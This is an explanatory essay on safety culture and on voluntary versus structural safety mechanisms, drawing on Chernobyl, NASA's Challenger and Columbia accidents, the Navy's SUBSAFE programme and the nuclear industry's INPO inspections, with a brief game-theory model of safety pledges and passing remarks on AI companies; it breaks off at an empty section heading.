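# Voluntary and Structural Ways of Securing Safety Culture in High-Hazard Industries and AI Companies

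## What safety culture is and why companies may fail to keep it up

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs, habits and priorities that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety in practice. The term comes from nuclear power, but managers, regulators and accident investigators now use it across high-hazard industries (those in which one failure can kill many people), such as aviation, chemicals and offshore oil. People have recently begun to apply it to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

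A company can choose to maintain its safety culture through promises, training and the example its managers set. Outsiders can also force a company that neglects safety to improve, by inspecting it, fining it or shutting it down. Most industries use both approaches, and people disagree about how much each contributes.

### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

On 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could supply electricity until the backup diesel generators took over. Power surged in the reactor, and explosions destroyed it. By September, 31 plant workers and firefighters had died and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people. In late August, Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The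 International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the agency's head, then wrote up the findings in a week.

The phrase "safety culture" first appeared in the IAEA's *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. INSAG placed the root cause in the "human element". In the Soviet account, the operators had repeatedly broken rules: they ran the reactor at too low a power, pulled out nearly all the control rods and switched off protection systems. INSAG therefore wanted better training, audits by people inside and outside the utility, and staff who stayed aware of what any departure from procedure might do. It said plants needed a "nuclear safety culture", backed by discipline, in addition to their formal procedures.

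Six years later, INSAG revised much of this diagnosis. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, moved the emphasis from the operators to the reactor's design and to the people who had designed, approved and regulated it. Two features of the design mattered most. The first was that extra steam in the cooling water could raise the power, which made more steam, and in the state the reactor had reached that night, nothing else in its physics offset the effect. The second was a defective emergency shutdown. Most control rods carried a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water, which also absorbs neutrons, out of the bottom of the core, and this briefly raised the power there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Ordering a shutdown in the wrong conditions could therefore make things worse, and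 INSAG thought this had probably happened.

Engineers had known about the rods since 1983, when the effect showed up at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. Many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, but almost all of them did on the night of the test. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had pointed to related problems, but nobody had told the Chernobyl operators what caused it. Yet in 1986 the Soviet experts had assured INSAG that 100 reactor-years of operation had produced no precursor. Information avoidance means failing to seek, pass on or act on information because it would be unwelcome. That motive is hard to prove from outside, but the failure to act on the Ignalina finding looks much like information avoidance.

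Several of the operators' "violations" turned out not to be violations. For instance, no rule forbade running below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had approved blocking the emergency cooling system. INSAG's members still thought the staff had shown poor judgement, above all in changing the test procedure on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, was not satisfied with the revision. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, published in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov (1995) disputed INSAG's view of how close to boiling the coolant was when it entered the core, and said he had pointed out the mistake to the IAEA's director general in 1987. Dyatlov, whom a Soviet court had sentenced to ten years for his part in the accident, had an obvious stake in the answer. But INSAG later admitted that its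 members had found the 1986 Soviet account plausible and had not tried to work out alternatives. The evidence came from the country under investigation, whose experts left out the rods.

Between the two reports, INSAG defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organizations and individuals which establishes that nuclear plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The agency has hardly changed the wording since. The 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, differs mainly in covering protection and safety in general. The definition is hard to apply because people can misjudge an issue's significance, as those who knew about the behaviour of the rods did when they judged it insignificant.

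INSAG called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural", though readers often take its definition to be only about attitudes. Its account begins with legislation and with regulators who have the staff, money and powers to work without interference. Inside the company, INSAG wanted safety units that report to senior management, and incentives that do not depend on output alone. It accepted that managers must sometimes punish gross negligence, but warned against punishing people in ways that lead them to hide errors. It also expected every organization to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions for organizations to ask themselves.

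The idea of safety culture spread widely. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, wrote in the foreword to the agency's *INSAG-15* (2002) that it had been vital to discussions of safety in many industries for a decade. The sociologist Susan Silbey searched news and academic databases for the phrase and reported in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that it appeared in more than 2,250 articles from 2000 to 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before and none before 1980.

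### Whether a good organization can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful their staff are. This challenges the assumption made so far that the way people run a dangerous system decides whether it fails. Perrow called such failures normal accidents and traced them to two properties that these systems combine. The first is complexity, which means that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and operators have to infer what is going on from indirect signs. The second is tight coupling, which means that the steps must follow in a fixed order with little slack, so a small fault spreads before anyone can step in. On this view, the choice is to redesign such a system or do without it.

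By contrast, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which had all avoided catastrophe despite seeming to offer many chances for it. Researchers came to call these high-reliability organizations and attributed their record to heavy training, built-in backups, a willingness to let the people nearest a problem decide, and above all constant attention to small anomalies. People in such organizations treat a minor fault as a symptom of a larger problem.

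In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this on a hard case, American nuclear weapons, using declassified records. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, so the system looked very reliable. As Silbey recounts, Sagan found repeated near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. The bomber was flying as a backup, to make sure that the United States could retaliate after any attack. Redundancy, which the Berkeley school recommends, had put the weapons in danger. Rival parts of the military also kept quiet about their near misses, so nobody learned much from them.

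Sagan's cases seriously weaken the idea that a clean record proves a good organization. They support Perrow less strongly, since no bomb produced a nuclear explosion. Both theories are also hard to disprove. Perrow can say that a system that has not failed may simply not have failed yet. Silbey complains that when an organization with all the right traits has an accident, high-reliability theorists blame poor management or alter the criteria of success. Chernobyl partly supports both theories. A reactor that can run away in seconds is about as tightly coupled as a machine gets. But people already had the means to prevent that disaster, since engineers had three years to fix the rods, and INSAG thought that competent independent review would have gone a long way towards averting it.

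Even if a good safety culture prevents accidents, managers may not be able to create one at will. Silbey describes culture as "emergent and indeterminate". In her view, it grows out of people's everyday actions and conflicts, and nobody can reliably turn it into a tool. She also thinks that talk of safety culture tends to focus on the workers with the least authority and to hide differences of power and interest within the company.

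Her best example is BP. An explosion at the company's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's own inquiry relied on surveys of attitudes and named worker fatigue as one root cause. An independent panel attributed the fatigue to management, which had met its production needs through routine overtime instead of hiring. BP's leaders had also taken their falling rate of personal injuries, such as slips and falls, as a sign that the refineries were under control, but that rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

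The IAEA is more hopeful and now offers a model that lets organizations set goals, make changes and measure progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. BP's leaders also thought they were measuring progress, so the model's usefulness depends heavily on what it measures. Silbey's broader suspicion, that talk of safety culture grew as regulation, unions and liability law weakened, has less evidence behind it. She claims only that the two happened together, and a count of articles can show little more than the timing. INSAG, however, had asked for a strong regulator from the start.

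### Promises, enforcement and four questions

A voluntary mechanism is a safety promise or practice that a company adopts and can drop without legal penalty. A structural mechanism keeps working even when the company would prefer it didn't, because someone else can check, punish or stop the company. A policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is at the voluntary end of the scale, while a licence, which an authority must grant before work starts and can later withdraw, is near the structural end. In between, a company may invite an auditor in but keep the right to withhold the findings, or firms may put pressure on one another, as American nuclear operators have done since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

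To place an arrangement on the scale, it helps to ask who writes the standard, who checks compliance, what the consequences of a breach are, and who can stop the work.

At Chernobyl, the state wrote the safety standards, but Unit 4 fell well short of those in force when it was designed. The state also checked compliance, through a regulator that INSAG found neither independent nor effective. Breaches had few consequences, since the authorities approved the reactor type although it failed many of the country's own requirements. The regulator could not stop the work against pressure for production. On the night of the accident, according to the IAEA's 1986 report, the station staff went ahead without formal approval from their own safety group. The system was structural on paper, with laws and an inspectorate, but close to voluntary in practice, so the name of an arrangement is a bad guide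 to its place on the scale.

### Two companies and a costly pledge

Chernobyl's managers had production goals but no competitor, while a private company usually has both. Suppose two companies sell the same hazardous product, and each has pledged to run a slow, expensive safety test before every release. The numbers are profits in arbitrary units, with the company's own profit listed first and its rival's second.

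| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the pledge** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company breaks the pledge** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival keeps its pledge, the company earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. If the rival breaks its pledge, the company earns 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. So the company earns 1 more by breaking its pledge, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both break their pledges and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or dishonest, and managers at both may sincerely prefer that everyone run the test.

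Now add a penalty P, which an enforcer imposes on a company that breaks its pledge with probability q. The expected cost of breaking is q times P. Against a rival that keeps its pledge, the company does better to keep its own when 3 is greater than 4 − qP. Against one that breaks, it does better to keep when 0 is greater than 1 − qP. Both conditions reduce to the same one:

qP > 1

If the enforcer catches one breach in four, q is 0.25 and the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than everything the breaker could earn. With a penalty of 5, breaking the pledge against an honest rival earns 2.75 on average, slightly less than keeping it. If the enforcer catches only one breach in twenty, the penalty must exceed 20, and a company may not have 20 to lose. Once a fine exceeds what the company has to lose, raising it further doesn't deter breaches, and only better inspection helps.

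Penalties can also make violations harder to detect, because staff who fear them may conceal more, as INSAG warns. Suppose a regulator raises the fine from 5 to 8, and staff respond by hiding more, so that the chance of detection, q, falls from 0.25 to 0.1. The expected fine for breaking the pledge then falls from 1.25 to 0.8, and the company no longer keeps it.

Among other things, the example leaves out that companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each values a unit of next year's profit at d units today, and abandons the pledge permanently once the other breaks it. Keeping the pledge forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth 4 now and 1 in every later year, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the pledge is more profitable whenever d is above one third, even without a regulator. That threshold is low for a settled industry, but the result assumes that each company soon notices the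 other's breach and that both expect to be in business for years. A company that believes the first to market will take everything has little reason to care about later years.

The model also leaves out reputation. Customers, employees and insurers can penalize a careless company by refusing to deal with it, but only if they find out about the carelessness, so a low q weakens this penalty just as it weakens a fine.

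The table also leaves out the harm a company suffers from a rival's accident, which may turn the public against the whole industry. This harm gives each company a stake in how the other behaves, but it does not by itself make the pledge hold. A rival's carelessness does the company the same harm whether or not the company is careful, so breaking the pledge still leaves it better off by 1. The company does, however, have more reason to want its rival inspected, even if it must accept the same inspections itself.

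## Spaceflight: how NASA discounted bad news before Challenger and Columbia

The two companies in the example above knew what their own safety tests had shown. In a large organization, senior managers may not know this even when colleagues a few levels below them do. NASA lost two space shuttles this way, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and fourteen astronauts died. NASA had no rival to beat to market, but it had a launch schedule to keep.

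### The record of damaged seals

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. Each booster was made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second as a backup.

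The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the problem to a 1977 test in which pressure opened a joint that engineers had expected it to close. Marshall's engineers objected to the design in writing, but Thiokol defended it, and the basic design did not change.

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. A year later Marshall reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, because the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but headquarters waived the requirement a week before the next flight.

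After more damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. This margin of about 5% assumed that the ring sealed in the first place. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches, nearly double the supposed maximum, and the gas then damaged the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, which required someone to resolve the problem or justify flying with it, but he waived it for six flights in a row.

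Technicians checked that the rings had seated by blowing air into each joint, but this safety check left holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As they raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol told the commission that they had known about the connection.

Some people at Thiokol were alarmed. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. In October a manager, Robert Ebeling, began his report on the seal-repair team with the word "HELP!" Yet in December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who first wrote the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff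 at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but the final reviews did not list the seals as an open problem because of it.

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had blown past a seal and left soot that Boisjoly described as jet black.

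According to the commission, Thiokol's engineers raised this on a conference call with NASA on the evening of 27 January. Robert Lund, their vice president, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy objected that NASA had no such limit and that adding one now might mean waiting until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, backed his engineers.

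Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended a launch.

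Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, but the evidence was also too weak to prove that they would hold, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose the argument.

It was less thin than it looked, however. The managers compared only the flights that had suffered damage, and these were spread between 53°F and 75°F without an obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage. At 66°F or above, 3 flights out of 20 had damaged seals. At 63°F or below, all 4 did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

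C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

All four cold flights came after technicians had raised the air pressure in these joints, which could also have caused the damage. But among the 15 flights after that change, damage occurred on all 4 cold ones and only 2 of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature had no effect, the chance of this would be about 1 in 90. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these odds suggest, because the commission drew its line between warm and cold after seeing the results. Nobody, including the engineers, made this comparison that night.

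The officials in charge of the launch did not hear about the concern over the seals. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report it to more senior officials. Later that night he and Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the seals. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known.

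### Normalization of deviance

For years, whenever an O-ring came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage and found grounds to call it acceptable. The next shuttle flew safely, and the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a known departure from the standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

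In Vaughan's account, managers mostly believed that the joint was safe. This differs from concealment, where someone hides a risk that they think others would find unacceptable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her explanation as a set of social, organizational and political conditions that obscured the danger. The commission was harsher on the managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, it concluded that they had known or should have known of the hazard and had failed to tell senior officials.

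The evidence supports Vaughan on what people believed. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying, which makes a cover-up unlikely. The commission has the better case on reporting, because NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about launch constraints, and Marshall did not.

Fear of punishment may deter a manager who is hiding something, but it has little effect on one who sincerely thinks there is nothing to hide. Such a manager needs a limit set in advance that only someone else can change.

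Sincere beliefs can also be badly wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI website by a former spacecraft engineer. NASA ultimately lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

### Columbia

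On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole in its front edge. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. All seven astronauts died.

The shuttle's original requirements allowed no debris. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted seven flights, including Columbia's last, on which foam had come off the same part of the tank, out of 72 with usable pictures. NASA logged the first case, in 1983, as an anomaly, which had to be resolved before the next flight, and closed it by repairing the shuttle's damaged tiles. Foam kept coming off, and by 1992 one office was calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". When foam gouged a booster in October 2002, managers declined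 to log an anomaly. They asked for an explanation but let its due date slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. Delaying flights would have endangered a deadline for building the International Space Station.

NASA's photo analysts saw the strike the day after launch, and it was larger than any before it. Three groups of engineers and analysts tried to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a "requirement" for pictures and found nobody who would say they had one. She ended the effort the same morning, about 90 minutes after NASA first approached the military. She later said she had not known that the engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures, but she had not asked them. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

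Without pictures, the engineers had to prove that the wing was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had described. They relied on a computer model calibrated on pieces of debris about 400 times smaller than the foam that hit the wing.

Notes from that week record Ham's view that even if they saw something, they couldn't do anything about it. After the accident, NASA studied this question and judged that a rescue would have been challenging but feasible. If managers had established the damage within the first week, workers going around the clock might have launched the shuttle Atlantis by 10 February, five days before Columbia's air-purifying supplies would have run out. Everything would have had to go right, and a second crew would have faced the same danger from foam.

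The Columbia accident board concluded that the institutional causes of Challenger "have not been fixed" (quoted in Spaceflight Now). In 1986, the Challenger commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA set up an office at headquarters, but the safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, and the board found the same arrangement in 2003.

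### The Navy's model and what NASA did with it

Warwick reported in Flight International that the board had "no confidence" that vigilance after an accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It wanted NASA to set up a technical authority, a body of engineers who would control the safety requirements and decide on every waiver, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The shuttle programme had been granting its own waivers, and 3,233 were in force for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

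One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the submarine safety program that the US Navy created in 1963, two months after USS Thresher sank. Applying the four questions from the first section to SUBSAFE and NASA shows how far their arrangements differed.

| | Shuttle programme before 2003 | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | The programme, which could also waive it | A technical authority separate from programme managers |
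| **Who checks** | Safety staff who depended on the programmes for money | A separate verification organization |
| **What a breach costs** | Often only a waiver | Limits on depth and manoeuvres until the submarine is certified |
| **Who can stop the work** | In practice, programme managers | The bodies that certify the submarine |

The Navy's checkers and its submarine builders both answer to the Navy, so a structural mechanism can come from inside the organization, but it must come from outside the chain of command responsible for the schedule.

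Accounts of SUBSAFE's record disagree about why USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Reflections on safety* attributes the loss to the Navy's failure, under schedule pressure, to certify the submarine. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, testifying for the Navy before the House Science Committee in October 2003, agreed that Scorpion had no certificate, but said the evidence indicated a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. He counted 16 submarines lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963, and none with a SUBSAFE certificate since. Scorpion's loss therefore doesn't show that the programme failed, and it isn't good evidence that the programme works. The drop from one loss every three years to none among certified submarines is impressive, though submarines also improved in other ways.

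NASA followed part of the advice. The board required only a plan for the technical authority before the next flight. NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, and later passed much of the daily work to the engineering offices of its field centres. BTW Media reports that an independent task group found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before flights resumed. Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam, so NASA stopped flights again to redesign the tank.

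The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence of reform. If the earlier rate of 2 losses in 113 flights had continued, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)^22, or about 68%.

### Four ways to avoid bad news

Information avoidance can happen at several points between a problem and a decision, and each calls for a different remedy.

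People may choose not to look, as NASA's managers did when they gave up on the pictures. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in an experiment published in 2007. Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5, and 74% chose the even split. In another version, participants saw only their own payoff but could click a button to see the stranger's for free. About 44% did not click, and selfish choices became more common. The experiment shows that people will turn down free information that might oblige them to act, but the stakes were only a few dollars, so it doesn't show how often managers do this.

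People who know bad news may not tell their superiors. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found in 1970 that people were less willing to pass on a message when the news was bad, and named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". Researchers who study whole companies call the withholding of concerns organizational silence. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with their bosses at least once. The sample was small, and the figure doesn't measure how often this happened. Columbia's engineers told the board that they had feared ridicule. NASA had an anonymous reporting system, much as aviation has confidential ones, but employees still had trouble getting dissent past the lower levels.

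Managers sometimes hear a warning but do not take it in. The engineers' briefing on Columbia's wing took 40 minutes, but the mission management team got a three-minute version. Its managers had already heard from a trusted tile expert that the damage was a routine maintenance matter, and they did not seek a second opinion. More reporting channels would not have helped much in this case.

The last way to discount bad news is to change the measure that produced it. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, held long-term bonds that would lose value if interest rates rose, and paid for them with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, published in April 2023, found that the bank's own risk model had shown it breaching its limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers changed the model to assume that deposits would stay longer.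 The measured risk fell, although the bank still held the same bonds and deposits. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Companies have to revise their models, and a revision that lowers the measured risk is not always wrong. This one was suspicious because it came after a breach, had little support, and spared the people who made it from having to act. NASA's managers did much the same when they stopped logging foam strikes as anomalies, and AI companies that set their own danger thresholds could do the same.

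### Appointing a devil's advocate

A common remedy is to appoint someone to argue the other side. The board thought a leader should play devil's advocate when everyone agrees.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and colleagues tested the idea in experiments published in 2001. Some groups had a member who sincerely disagreed, and others had a member assigned to disagree. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than the assigned one did in any of the three versions tested. Assigned dissenters could also backfire by prompting members to think of new arguments for what they already believed. A likely reason is that nobody has to worry about changing the mind of someone who is playing a part.

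These were short laboratory discussions that measured people's thinking, not whether anyone avoided a disaster. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments was more favorable to the method, finding that decision-makers who heard a devil's advocate did better than those who heard only ordinary expert advice. So an appointed critic is probably better than none, but a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees.

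NASA had people who were sincere about safety. When Thiokol reversed its advice, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after it ended. Marshall's managers told him the matter was not his concern but that they would pass on his comments as advice.

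## Nuclear power: operators who inspect each other under a federal licence

Unlike NASA, which largely inspected itself, American nuclear power plants have two sets of outside inspectors. One works for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. The other works for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company that the plants' owners created and fund. INPO's teams include people on loan from other owners' plants. INPO is the usual example of successful industry self-regulation, in which firms in an industry set rules and enforce them on each other, but it has always been backed by the NRC's authority.

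### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The accident injured nobody but destroyed the reactor. Valves had failed this way eleven times before, but nobody had spread the news across the industry (Blandford and May, 2012, *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*). One of those failures happened in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was running at low power and escaped damage.

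President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It found that the plant's owner had trained its operators as the NRC required, but that the requirements were "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) called for a stricter regulator. It also called for the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", because obeying the rules did not guarantee safety. Congress had split the NRC off in 1974 from an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the commission was worried by signs that the old promotional outlook had survived.

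The utilities founded INPO while the commission was still investigating, when they had good reason to expect tougher regulation. They chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the Navy's nuclear programme, to head it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), an article about a proposal to copy INPO in offshore oil, says the utilities founded it on the commission's recommendation, but the commission's report already calls INPO "recently created" and suggests it for the job.

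### How the inspections work

INPO writes its standards with its members and sets them above what the law requires. The standards cover management and training as well as equipment, and a utility can't use a union agreement, for example, as an excuse for not meeting them. When INPO sees a worrying pattern of events across the industry, it can issue recommendations that every member must follow.

About every two years, a team visits each plant to judge it against these standards. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) put a typical team at 15 to 20 people, some of them reactor operators from other utilities. Among other things, the team watches the plant's crews handle simulated emergencies. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, estimates that utilities lent 650 people for this work on short assignments in 2025,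 in addition to the roughly 375 who work at INPO.

At the end of a visit, the team meets the utility's chief executive and privately rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of safety is "substantially reduced"). INPO began making these overall assessments in 1983 and later turned them into numbers. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO's president then showed the ratings to all the chief executives together at a closed session of the annual conference. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among people who knew that his plant was endangering their business.

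The rating also affects what a utility pays for insurance. Most owners insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, and have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with NEIL. Blandford and May report that insurers use the ratings to set premiums and that investors use them to judge utility shares. INPO can also suspend a member. It had never done so by 2007, but said suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance, which the NRC requires operators to carry.

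If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility's managers. If they don't report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

| | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | INPO and its member utilities | The NRC, under federal law |
| **Who checks** | INPO staff and peers from other utilities | Federal inspectors, some of them stationed at the plant |
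| **What a breach costs** | A poor rating, pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | Closer inspection, fines, loss of the licence |
| **Who can stop the work** | Nobody at INPO, though losing insurance could force a shutdown | The NRC |

### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two reactors, went through most of these steps. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

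INPO's evaluators told the chief executive in December 1984 that performance was declining. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. They found 431 shortfalls, according to the advocacy group Three Mile Island Alert. The company's managers were defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive again, and in April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to see him and his deputy in private. The NRC was also pressing the company. It issued a $200,000 penalty that June over a string of operator errors, and its chairman met the chief executive in November.

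INPO saw some improvement in October 1986 and raised the rating to 4. Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional, which the operators resented. The engineers told management what they were seeing, without result, and then went to the NRC. Allan McDonald had no such regulator to call when he argued against the Challenger launch. The NRC received the information on 24 March 1987, and a week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

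Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. One witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Even then the company blamed the operators, moved its managers around and resisted showing INPO its internal investigation. INPO gave the plant another 5 in September 1987. When a team presented more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganized. Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the board. His letter called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held headquarters mainly responsible. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin forwarded it on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The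 Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the company also had to pay a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. The NRC did not vote to allow a restart until April 1989, and two years without power from two large reactors must have cost far more than the fine.

INPO had identified the problems more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings had changed little. Its evaluators also missed the sleeping, and raised the plant's rating five months before the NRC learned of it. The shutdown order gave INPO's criticism the force it had lacked. Both INPO and the NRC rejected the company's claim that the fault lay only at the plant, but INPO's Pate could tell the board so on behalf of the other utilities, and could bring in the insurer.

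### Why the utilities accepted inspection

Rees argues that operators inspect each other because, after Three Mile Island, they all knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the operator's own insurance. People in the industry still give the same reason as Rees. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, quotes Place, an INPO executive, as saying that a significant event at any plant "creates challenges for the entire industry".

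As in the example of the two companies, the shared danger gives each utility a reason to want the others inspected. Rees's argument explains well why the utilities built INPO. He also thought INPO had given the industry a common morality, so that managers complied partly to keep their peers' respect, and he called this communitarian regulation. Peach Bottom fits that part of the theory poorly, since its executives tolerated their peers' disapproval for years. But Rees also gave the NRC a large role, as the threat that made INPO hard to ignore.

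The utilities also had an advantage over most industries because, in 1979, most of them were local monopolies with state-controlled prices. They could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, and a utility that broke a safety pledge might save money but wouldn't win customers from neighbouring utilities. Utilities kept sharing safety information through INPO after some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so monopoly may have mattered more for starting the scheme than for keeping it going.

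### The improvement and who deserves credit

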